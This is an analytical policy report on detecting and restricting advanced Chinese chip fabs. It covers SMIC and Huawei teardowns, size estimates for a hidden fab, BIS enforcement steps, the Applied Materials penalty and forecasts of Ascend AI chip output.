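The 2022 finding also left doubt about how capable the process was, because a Bitcoin chip is easier to manufacture than a phone processor. It repeats a simple calculation and lacks the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, launched on 29 August 2023, settled the question. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) noted that the phone's specifications gave no information on the power of its chipset. Within a week of the launch, TechInsights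 had found that SMIC made the phone's Kirin 9000s processor on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* says this process could make a complete phone processor, including its embedded memory.

The laboratory worked quickly, but it couldn't start until the phone went on sale. CSIS says SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, more than three years before the phone's release. A government that waited for a teardown would have missed the whole period in which a plant develops its process and buys its tools.

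Later teardowns show why one measurement is not enough. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights identified SMIC's next process in Huawei's Kirin 9030. SMIC had not published a roadmap that settled the matter, and observers had disagreed over whether the chip was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (June 2026), Ahmad and Wagner measured a minimum wire spacing of 32.5 nm, about 10% tighter than in Intel's latest laptop chips, but found that the overall density only matched TSMC's older N6 process. Judged by wire spacing alone, SMIC would look several years more advanced than it is.

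Outside laboratories can get a phone chip to examine because anyone can buy a phone. But if a government put every AI chip from a secret plant into its own data centres, those laboratories could get a sample only if someone smuggled one out.

### Estimating output and size

Sales of a product can give a rough estimate of how many wafers went into it. CSIS reported that Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new 7 nm chip in 2023. The Kirin 9000s measures 107 mm², so about 600 fit on a 300 mm wafer. At an assumed yield of 50%:

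20 million / (600 × 0.50) ≈ 67,000 wafers

If SMIC made these chips over a year, it needed about 5,600 wafers a month for them alone. The estimate relies on a sales forecast and a guessed yield, so it could easily be off by half. It also covers the company's total production and can't be divided between its plants.

For a plant that has not sold anything yet, an investigator has to work from its equipment. The number of immersion scanners it needs is:

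scanners = wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer / exposures per scanner per month

If an immersion scanner handles 150 wafers an hour while running, and runs 70% of the time, it makes 150 × 720 × 0.70 = 75,600 exposures in a 720-hour month. If a 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, a plant that processes 1,000 wafers a month needs 40,000 exposures, or about half of one scanner's time. A plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month needs 400,000 exposures, which takes six scanners.

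The other figures below combine numbers from large commercial fabs with further assumptions:

- **Tools and cleanroom.** Intel's 1,200 production tools and the 40,000 m² of cleanroom described by Semiconductor Digest come from different fabs, but together they suggest about 33 m² per tool. If such a fab processes 50,000 wafers a month, a plant with 10,000 needs about 240 tools. Adding a quarter for multiple patterning gives 300. The smaller plant still needs at least one of nearly everything, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's figure of over a hundred pieces of equipment sets its minimum at about 100 tools.
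- **Power.** At an assumed 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, the larger plant draws about 28 megawatts (MW). The smaller one would draw 2.8 MW in proportion, but its air handling and cooling run whatever the output, so doubling that figure is more realistic.
- **Staff.** Assume one technician for every three tools on each of four shifts, and an equal number of engineers and support staff.

| | 1,000 wafers a month | 10,000 wafers a month |
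|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 1 | 6 |
| All production tools | about 100 | about 300 |
| Cleanroom | about 3,300 m² | about 10,000 m² |
| Power | about 6 MW | about 28 MW |
| Staff | about 270 | about 800 |

The number of scanners the larger plant needs depends heavily on the assumptions. It would need three if each wafer takes 30 exposures and the scanners handle 200 wafers an hour and run 80% of the time. It would need 14 if each wafer takes 60 exposures and the scanners handle 100 an hour and run 60% of the time. The smaller plant needs one or two in either case. The power and staff figures could be wrong by a factor of two.

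#### What could be hidden

The smaller plant's cleanroom would cover about half a football pitch. It could fit inside an existing electronics factory, and its 6 MW electrical load would not stand out in an industrial district. The plant's single scanner would be one of roughly 340 immersion machines in China. A government could probably conceal such a plant from anyone who relied on satellite images and electricity data.

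An unlisted plant would be much harder to conceal from suppliers. Most of its roughly 100 machines would have to be foreign, and several would need regular servicing. Hundreds of employees and many construction workers would also know about the plant. China could make suppliers less likely to notice by using second-hand machines or moving machines from known plants, but its engineers would then have to keep them running without the suppliers' help.

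The larger plant would be very hard to hide, because it would probably need its own substation and hundreds of large crates would arrive over many months. But its owner could build it openly and present it as a 28 nm plant.

The number of scanners can help test such a claim. A 28 nm wafer might need only 10 immersion exposures. On that assumption, a plant with a declared capacity of 25,000 wafers a month needs four immersion scanners at 28 nm and 14 at 7 nm. If the owner orders 14, the supplier has good reason to ask why. The owner might answer that the plant will expand, and an investigator could check that against the size of the cleanroom and the number of other tools on order.

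The estimate leaves out memory and packaging, which would have to come from other hidden plants or from known plants that divert part of their output.

### False alarms

A test that seems accurate can still produce many false alarms when advanced plants are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 unlisted plants make advanced chips, and that the test catches 90% of the advanced plants and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

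| | Advanced plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 81 |

Half of the 18 flagged plants are not advanced. If BIS listed all 18, it would cut off nine ordinary chipmakers and still miss one advanced plant. If only two of the 100 plants were advanced, about 85% of the flagged plants would be ordinary.

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would narrow the 18 flagged plants to about eight advanced plants and one ordinary one, but the two tests together would miss about two of the ten advanced plants. The gain shrinks if the same feature causes errors in both tests. For example, a large power supply and a large cleanroom may both show only that the plant is big. A surplus of scanners and a report from an employee are a better combination, because they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

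No one knows the error rates for detecting chip plants, and they are poorly known even for data centres, which have been studied more closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that no published study gives the rate of false alarms when investigators use power consumption to detect AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten base their main detection threshold on a single open analysis of satellite images. The classifier in that analysis found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, but four misses are too few to establish a rate.

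A flag is weak evidence, so it is a better reason to investigate than to impose a ban. If the plant is operating lawfully, asking a supplier for its order history does little harm, but listing it can damage the business for years.

### Hidden plants under an AI agreement

Some researchers have proposed treaties that would limit advanced AI development by controlling the chips it needs. Under such a treaty, a country could have a reason to hide a chip plant from inspectors as well as from exporters. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes three ways to make chips in secret: a declared plant could under-report its output or install undeclared machines, or a country could build an undeclared plant. He suggests putting instruments on machines to catch under-reporting and inspecting declared plants for secret rooms. To find undeclared plants,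 he would use satellites and other remote surveillance, monitor suppliers' sales, and resolve suspicions with short-notice inspections.

The proposals pay more attention to known plants than to hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that six included tracking of chip production, while three included inspections of fabs and two included export controls on fab equipment. Their paper, from July 2026, argues that hidden fabs are not yet a pressing problem but could become one:

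1. A treaty would set a threshold, an amount of computing power above which a country could break the agreement.
2. Frontier AI chips currently depend on a few companies and on plants so large and complex that nobody could build one in secret. The authors expect this to remain true for the next few years.
3. Better algorithms will let developers do dangerous things with less computing power, so the threshold will have to fall.
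4. A country could then break the agreement with a smaller and simpler fab, which it might be able to hide.
5. Even so, that fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre where its chips ran. Inspectors would therefore lose track of hidden data centres first.

The size estimate only partly supports the second step. A plant for 1,000 wafers a month needs a 3,300 m² cleanroom and 6 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 2,000 m² and 10 MW, and they accept that a determined government might hide one. So size alone would not prevent a government from hiding a fab. Complexity is the stronger obstacle, especially for frontier chips, which require EUV machines. A hidden 7 nm plant would not need those machines, but it would make weaker chips.

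Scher and Thiergart also think covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and they suggest monitoring the hundreds to thousands of people with the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through channels that leave records. The same reasoning applies to foreign chipmaking tools, but it will apply less as Chinese plants buy more machines from Naura, AMEC and Shanghai Aishengna, whose records foreign governments cannot see.

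The fourth step also needs a qualification, because halving output from 1,000 to 500 wafers a month would not halve the size of the plant, which would still need nearly every type of tool. A lower threshold would help a violator more by letting it use an older process, since China can make more of the tools for that process itself. The plant would be easier to equip in secret, though it would have to make more chips to reach the same computing power.

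Whether the fifth step holds depends on how low the threshold is. If 60 large processors fit on a wafer and the yield is 25%, the smaller plant makes 15,000 processors a month. At 1 kW each, including cooling, they would need 15 MW to run, more than twice the plant's own consumption. A year's output would need 180 MW. At that scale the data centre would be easier to find than the plant, unless its owner spread the chips over many sites. With a threshold of 100 chips, Koopmanschap and Barten are clearly right that the plant is easier to find, because 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container and no 7 nm plant could be anywhere near that small.

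Barnett and colleagues propose a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which they say rival countries could easily verify for themselves. Checking that a known plant has shut down is fairly simple, because its power use falls and deliveries stop. Current export controls require the harder task of telling 7 nm production from 28 nm production. Under a halt, inspectors would still have to find any undeclared plants.

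### Comparison with uranium enrichment

Inspectors searching for secret uranium enrichment plants can detect, from some distance, the distinctive particles that centrifuges scatter when they make weapons-grade uranium. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A finished chip comes closest, because its dimensions reveal the process that made it, but an investigator has to get hold of one.

In other ways, a fab is harder to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. An enrichment plant that could supply a small weapons programme needs far less power than a 7 nm fab, and uranium and the equipment to process it come from many more sources than advanced chipmaking tools do. Iran admitted to a secret enrichment plant in 2009, and a suspected North Korean one became public only in 2018.

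The biggest difference from nuclear inspections is that no agreement lets foreign inspectors into Chinese chip plants. For now, an outside government can count the scanners in one only with help from an insider or from the companies that supplied them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 under agreements that countries had accepted. Baker thinks there are few enough advanced fabs for a similar system to handle.

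## Stopping supply to a plant once it is suspected

Officials who suspect that a plant makes advanced chips rarely have proof, and the plant keeps receiving machines while they look for it. BIS can take six steps, each needing more evidence than the one before. It can skip steps or take several at once. The times in the table are rough estimates, based mostly on Chinese cases since 2020.

| Step | Evidence needed | Usual time | What the plant can do meanwhile |
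|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the exporter | A suspicion | Days to weeks | Keep taking deliveries, often unaware of the inquiry |
| End-use visit | A suspicion, plus Beijing's consent | Months, or never | Prepare for the visitors |
| Letter to suppliers | An unacceptable risk of a prohibited use | Weeks | Order from companies that received no letter |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, from specific facts | Two months to over two years | Stock up before BIS publishes the listing |
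| Investigation of a supplier | Records and witnesses | Years | Run the machines it has received |
| Penalty | Proof of a violation, or a settlement | Up to five years after the first shipment | The same |

### Questions and visits

American exporters must keep their shipping records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. BIS can also send a supplier a "red flag letter" warning it about a customer. The letter doesn't impose a licence requirement, but a supplier that ignores it will struggle to claim later that it had no reason to know. Requests for sales data can produce a lot of information. The House Select Committee on the CCP took 11 months to collect such data from all five toolmakers, two of them foreign, and write its report.

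In an end-use visit, officials go to the plant to check that a machine is at the declared address and doing the declared work. American officials have no legal powers in China, so they can do this only if the Chinese government agrees. Under a 2004 understanding, BIS sends its request to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit and sends its own people along. A plant can't easily cooperate without the ministry, because a 2021 Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval.

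Site visits are a poor way to catch a plant that lies about its node, because with a few weeks' notice it can stop running advanced wafers until the inspectors leave. The Chinese government also has little reason to help expose a plant it paid for.

Since October 2022, BIS has tried to deter governments from refusing its visits. If a government blocks a visit for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, and suppliers then need a signed statement from the buyer even for goods that require no licence. After another 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List. In response, Beijing allowed more visits, and BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List in December 2022. But a plant can keep buying machines during those 120 days. At the rate SemiAnalysis estimated for 2024, Huawei's network would have bought $2.4 billion of foreign tools in that time.

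### Letters and listings

A letter to suppliers is the fastest way to stop a sale. BIS sent one to Applied Materials about SMIC on 25 September 2020, 12 weeks before it put SMIC on the Entity List. In 2022 it sent letters to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA about advanced Chinese plants, and to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips. It later turned those restrictions into general rules. According to Newsmax, the Trump administration has used letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations.

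A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't normally publish it. A supplier without a letter may not know that its competitors have stopped selling, and the plant can buy from that supplier instead. The SMIC letter also covered only certain items, while the listing covered everything under U.S. jurisdiction.

The committee of departments that decides on listings must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal, unless its members agree to wait. Most of the delay therefore comes earlier, while officials gather evidence and decide whether they want to act. Even after a listing, BIS usually lets goods already in transit reach the buyer.

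### The Hua Hong case

On 16 March 2026, Reuters reported that Huali, the contract chipmaking business of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7 nm process at its plant in Shanghai. Reuters cited four people familiar with the matter, three of whom said Huawei was involved. Until then, SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make such chips. The work had begun in 2025 at Fab 6, the most advanced of the group's seven plants. SiCarrier, which supported the work, had tested its machines at a site in Shenzhen that year.

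One of the sources said that Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, was already using the plant's 7 nm line for a test tape-out. BIS had put Biren on the Entity List in 2023, and the company lost access to TSMC soon afterwards. Reuters could not find out how Huali had reached 7 nm, how efficient the process was or which big suppliers' machines it used.

Within about six weeks of the Reuters report, the Commerce Department had written to at least a handful of suppliers. People familiar with the letters believed that the recipients included Lam, Applied Materials and KLA. The letters covered tools and other materials for Fab 6 and for Fab 8a, which was thought to be still under construction. BIS may have taken longer than six weeks, since officials may have been working on the case before Reuters published.

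The letters probably matter most for Fab 8a. Fab 6 could keep using the machines it had, but an unfinished plant has few machines to use. One of the sources told Reuters that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or one switching to more advanced chips.

The letters left two possible gaps. The first is machines that American companies build abroad. The footnote 5 rule probably does not cover these machines, since BIS is not known to have listed Hua Hong. BIS has not published the letters, so outsiders can't check whether they cover the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries, as McGuire's condition requires.

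The second gap is that foreign competitors can still supply the plant. An American letter does not stop Tokyo Electron from shipping an etching machine from Japan, or ASML from shipping an immersion machine that needs no Dutch licence. Hua Hong could also buy more from Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier and Shanghai Aishengna.

Hua Hong has since gone ahead with its plans for Huali. *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September the group's foundry company completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5% of Huali. When the company announced the deal in December 2025, it also planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.10 billion) for upgrades and research at the plant. The plant therefore has money for any tools it can still get. Huali had planned to have its first 7 nm capacity ready by the end of 2026 but has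 not said whether it is on schedule.

The MATCH Act would close much of the second gap if Congress passed it.

### The Applied Materials case

In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for supplying SMIC without licences. The company admits the conduct described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

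The machines were ion implanters, which Applied Materials made in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In spring 2020 its trade compliance staff began discussing how to move part of the work to South Korea, because they expected new restrictions on customers such as SMIC. The day after the BIS letter of September 2020 arrived, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

Under this plan, workers in Gloucester partly built each machine for a specific SMIC order. They sent it, with nearly all the parts needed to finish it, to a Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested it and then shipped it to China. There it was joined to a safety enclosure and a wafer-handling unit, both of which came from Singapore and were outside U.S. jurisdiction.

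Applied Materials believed that the Korean work made the machines foreign. Its compliance staff relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law that does not appear in the export regulations, and gave a lot of weight to the hours worked in Korea. When the company's software blocked a shipment to SMIC, staff overrode the block if the machine met their checklist. BIS concluded that the machines were still American because production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts had come from there.

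Applied Materials also sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester. While it waited, one of its managers warned that competitors were approaching SMIC and offering immediate delivery. SMIC told the company that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing plants.

The BIS order lists 56 violations. Fifty-four were completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth $118,450,150 in total. The other two were attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, worth $3.9 million each. The penalty of $252,500,300 is twice the combined value of $126,250,150.

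The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes the penalty as the legal maximum and the second-highest the agency has ever imposed. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing, *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test*, is therefore wrong to call it a record, unless it means a record for a narrower kind of case.

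| Compared with | Amount | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal shipments, including attempts | $126 million | 2 times |
| A year's implanter sales to SMIC | $112–150 million | 1.7 to 2.3 times |
| A year's business with SMIC | over $1 billion | about a quarter or less |
| The company's revenue in fiscal 2022 | $25.8 billion | 1% |

A fine of twice the sales looks severe, but it deters a company only if the company expects BIS to catch it. If a sale earns a profit of 40% (an assumed figure) and the fine is 200% of the price, then breaking the rule pays on average whenever the chance of being caught is below:

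0.40 / 2.00 = 20%

The break-even point is higher if the sale also protects other business with the same customer, as Applied Materials thought it did. According to the order, the violations resulted from a legal mistake, so the company may never have weighed the odds this way, though another company might.

The settlement also includes a three-year ban on Applied Materials' exports, which BIS suspended on condition that the company pays on time and completes two audits of its sales to China. The ban would cost the company far more than the fine, but it would also disrupt chip plants worldwide, so BIS would be reluctant to enforce it. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied Materials.

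The penalty came nearly five years after the first completed shipment. Freifeld and Ward write in Reuters that the news agency revealed in 2023 a criminal investigation into the shipments. SMIC kept the machines throughout, and BIS has no way to make it return them.

The law on this route is now stricter but still partly unclear. According to the law firm Fenwick, BIS has since extended U.S. jurisdiction to certain foreign-made tools in shipments involving SMIC. ArentFox Schiff complains that the order gives no clear standard for when a product becomes foreign. BIS rejected an arrangement in which nearly everything came from Massachusetts, but it did not say how much a company must make or buy abroad. For a buyer outside the footnote 5 rule, such as an unlisted plant, U.S. jurisdiction over a machine can still depend on that amount.

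### How much the delay allowed

PXW and its sister plants show how much equipment can arrive before BIS acts. The House Select Committee on the CCP published lists of top customers but not the dates of their first orders, so the table gives the period in which each plant is known to have been a customer.

| Plant | Founded | Known dealings with toolmakers | Listed | Founding to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
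| PXW | 2021 | Top customer of ASML and Tokyo Electron, 2022–2024 | December 2022 | 1 to 2 years |
| SwaySure | 2022 | Top customer of all five, 2022–2024 | December 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| PST | About 2021 or 2022 | Top customer of all five, 2022–2024 | December 2024 | About 3 years |
| SiEn | 2018 | ASML sought U.S. licences to supply it, 2023–2024 | December 2024 | 6 to 7 years |

Measuring from a plant's founding overstates BIS's delay, especially for SiEn, which began by making older chips. Measuring from the first public warning is fairer. BIS listed PXW two months after Bloomberg wrote about it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's warning about Huawei's secret plants became public in August 2023, more than 15 months before BIS listed SwaySure, PST and SiEn. BIS listed those three only 47 days after the committee's leaders named them in a letter. It probably already had most of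 the evidence when the letter was sent.

The amount each plant installed is not public, but SemiAnalysis's estimates for the whole network give an upper limit. If the network spent $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, 27% more than the year before, it spent about $5.7 billion in 2023. Counting 11 months of 2024:

$5.7 billion + (11/12 × $7.3 billion) ≈ $12.4 billion

According to BIS's order against Applied Materials, SMIC bought 180 machines from the company between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, an average of about $7.8 million each. At that price, $12.4 billion would buy about 1,600 machines, more than five times as many as a 7 nm plant needs to process 10,000 wafers a month. The real number was probably lower, because immersion scanners cost many times more. Some of the machines also went to memory production or to plants other than these four.

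PXW must have received only a small share of the American machines, because the network bought almost nothing in 2022 and BIS listed PXW at the end of that year. SwaySure and PST could buy from all five toolmakers throughout the two years when most of the network's orders arrived. SiEn may have installed many machines before it had any connection to Huawei.

In 2024, each month of delay let the network buy about $600 million in tools from all suppliers. More than half of the network's tools came from American companies, so the delay may have allowed $6 billion or more of American sales. Listing the sister plants together with PXW would not have kept all of that equipment from them, because they could have ordered some of it from Tokyo Electron instead.

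### Proposed remedies

#### More staff for BIS

The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS to have more money for investigators and analysts, modern computer systems and more freedom in hiring. These changes would cost little compared with the value of the trade BIS oversees. Fifty analysts, at an assumed $250,000 each per year, would cost $12.5 million a year, less than Huawei's network spent on foreign tools in an average day in 2024.

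More staff would help most with work like tracing the shared owner of PXW, SwaySure and PST, which an analyst can do from company registers. More staff could also decide licence applications faster. Applied Materials sped up its Korean plan partly because it feared losing SMIC as a customer while its applications were pending.

The main objection to hiring more staff is that it can't make up for a lack of evidence or political will. Fifty more analysts would not get inspectors into a Chinese plant, and they would not have stopped the US government from trading away the Affiliates Rule for rare earths.

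#### Rewards for whistleblowers

The committee also wants a law that pays people who report export violations. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty. At those rates, an employee who reported the Korean shipments could have received $25–76 million. Many people at Applied Materials knew about the plan, and a report in early 2021 might have stopped most of the 54 shipments.

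Companies may object that large rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government instead of warning their own compliance department. Rewards can also attract weak accusations, and BIS would need staff to review them.

A bigger problem is that most sales to unlisted plants seem to have been legal, so there would be no penalty to share with informants. Congress could instead authorise fixed payments for information that leads BIS to list a plant or write to its suppliers. An engineer at a toolmaker who noticed 7 nm work in a "28 nm" plant would then have a reason to report it even if the sale was lawful.

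#### Sales only to final users

The committee also proposes requiring toolmakers to sell only to the company that will use the machine and to notify BIS of exports. This would make it harder for a buyer to take delivery at a warehouse and send the machine on to an advanced plant. It would also give BIS a list of machines and addresses, which it now has to request or piece together.

The rule would make buying harder for universities and small chipmakers that use distributors, and for plants that lease their equipment from finance companies. It would also not stop a plant from ordering in its own name, as SwaySure and PST did.

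#### Location tracking in tools

The committee would also require technology that reports a machine's location. A chipmaking tool is easier to track than a chip, since it weighs several tonnes and rarely moves. Japanese makers of precision machine tools already fit sensors that lock a machine if someone moves it, and only the maker can unlock it. A similar lock on an etching machine would make an illegal transfer much harder.

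Tracking the machines' locations would miss two of the evasion routes, because neither requires moving a machine. SMIC's wafer bridge carries wafers to the machine, and a plant that secretly switches from 28 nm to 7 nm keeps its machines in place. A record of how many times a scanner exposes each wafer would reveal more than the scanner's location. But chipmakers treat such data as trade secrets, and Chinese chipmakers would be unlikely to agree to send it to a foreign government.

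Chinese buyers would also see a remote lock as a way for the US government to shut down their plants, which would give them another reason to choose Chinese tools. The requirement would come too late for machines already in China, unless toolmakers could add the lock during servicing.

#### Treating all plants as one

McGuire wants country-wide controls on every tool capable of advanced production, because he thinks China builds plants too quickly for lists of named companies to keep up. Under such controls, SwaySure, PST and Fab 6 would have needed licences from their first order, as long as the controls also covered tools from allied countries.

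In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft argues for a narrower version that would cover only immersion lithography. A ban would reach unlisted plants as well as listed ones, since both depend mainly on ASML for immersion machines. Brown also thinks a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely than a sudden one to provoke another crisis over rare earths. But a gradual restriction would allow more stockpiling.

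The main objection to any country-wide ban is still the harm to plants that make ordinary chips. In July 2026, Beijing also condemned the plan to put chip restrictions into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Dutch opposition matters more in practice, because ASML and its records are in the Netherlands. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that his priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The next day ten Dutch lawmakers proposed asking the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach over foreign companies. If Washington imposed the ban anyway, it would need a reluctant Dutch government's help to check where ASML's machines went.

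## Estimating the effect on AI compute

Restrictions on a plant matter for AI only through the chips that the plant cannot make, or makes worse. To judge its controls, a government therefore has to estimate how many AI chips the other country produces and how good they are. For a given design:

AI chips a year = wafers a year × candidate dies per wafer × yield / dies per chip

A die is one rectangular piece of silicon cut from the wafer. A candidate die is complete but may not work. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging can hold the output of finished chips below the number of working dies. The computing power added is the number of finished chips times the performance of each.

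### From wafers to Ascend chips

Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. It joins two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that published a detailed model of Huawei's production. By area alone a 300 mm wafer would hold 106 such dies, but many at the round edge would be incomplete, which leaves about 80. The *Financial Times*, as TrendForce relays it, reported that Huawei had doubled its yield in a year to nearly 40%. At that yield:

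80 × 0.40 / 2 = 16 chips per wafer

200,000 chips / 16 = 12,500 wafers a year

That is just over 1,000 wafers a month, about the size of the small plant a government might be able to hide. The table shows how many 910Cs a year other combinations would produce if nothing else were in short supply.

| Yield | 1,000 wafers a month | 5,000 wafers a month | 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96,000 | 480,000 | 1.9 million |
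| 30% | 144,000 | 720,000 | 2.9 million |
| 40% | 192,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| 60% | 288,000 | 1.4 million | 5.8 million |

SMIC could probably spare a few thousand wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts its capacity for 7 nm and smaller processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware) reports that SMIC wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same wafers.

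Packaging takes a further share. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, which would reduce the 16 chips per wafer to about 13.

By specification, a 910C has about 80% of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. DeepSeek's researchers found that it achieved only 60% of the H100's performance in practice. So 200,000 units of the 910C are equivalent to about 160,000 H100s by specification and 120,000 by DeepSeek's measure.

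### When memory becomes the limit

Each 910C needs 128 GB of HBM, or eight stacks of 16 GB. A wafer that yields 16 chips therefore uses 128 stacks.

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 chips, and SMIC could make the processors for them with 1,300 wafers a month at 40% yield. If CXMT were the only source of memory, neither more wafers nor a better yield would let Huawei finish more chips, because the extra dies would have no memory. Huawei could finish all the chips in the table's first column at yields of up to 40%, but it could not reach any of the larger totals.

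Huawei has produced more than this because it had foreign memory. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in December 2024, between the announcement of the HBM restrictions and the compliance deadline. Those 7 million stacks would be enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than any published estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2025.

With other suppliers included, China had about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. By its count, Huawei had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those lost in faulty packages. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

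Huawei's chip prices suggest that the shortage is real. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, says that Huawei had raised the indicated price of its newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20–50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Chinese companies were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's far more powerful B300 at roughly $40,000.

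### Why estimates for 2025 differ fourfold

The U.S. government gave the lowest estimate. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to *AS Sebut Huawei China Hanya Sanggup Produksi 200.000 Chip AI Tahun Ini* (2025), an Indonesian article that relays Reuters. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who estimated 300,000 to 400,000. The bank Mizuho expected sales of more than 700,000 despite a yield of only about 30%, according to Saleem's *Mizuho*.

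| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Planned output |
| Mizuho | over 700,000 | Sales of the 910 series |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Units produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Units shipped, of which 653,000 were 910Cs |

McGuire also says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's own article gives 805,000 for that year and, assuming Huawei gets no more foreign memory, about 300,000 for 2026. McGuire may have mixed up the two years.

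Much of the remaining gap probably depends on whether an estimate includes chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts. Between 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy company in breach of U.S. rules. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025. Treating all the 2024 chips as 910Bs, the two years' output required:

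507,000 + (2 × 653,000) + 152,000 ≈ 2.0 million dies

Even if one package in five failed, Huawei would have needed only about 2.5 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in those two years. McGuire raises the same possibility, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in a 910C. Patel and colleagues disagree. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs, though a memory shortage would delay many of them.

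Kessler's figure of 200,000 may be about right if he meant only what China could make itself, and 800,000 may also be right for finished chips. He had a reason to present the controls as effective, although he warned Congress not to take comfort from the number. The smaller number matters more for judging tool controls, because Huawei cannot count on another 3 million dies from TSMC.

### Estimates for 2026

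Forecasts for 2026 range from about 300,000 chips to 2 million. Patel and colleagues gave the low figure, which assumes Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. McGuire used 1 million as his central case and 2 million as a deliberately high one. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to roughly double output of its top AI chip, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

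Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, the same number that the *Wall Street Journal* says Huawei expects to ship. Epoch AI built its estimate up from each supply of memory. The last column converts the chips to H100 equivalents based on their specifications.

| Chip | Memory | Units | Worth in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
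| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Patel and colleagues' forecast was too low mainly because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models. But Huawei used it in a chip that processes a user's request before the model starts to answer, a step that depends less on fast memory.

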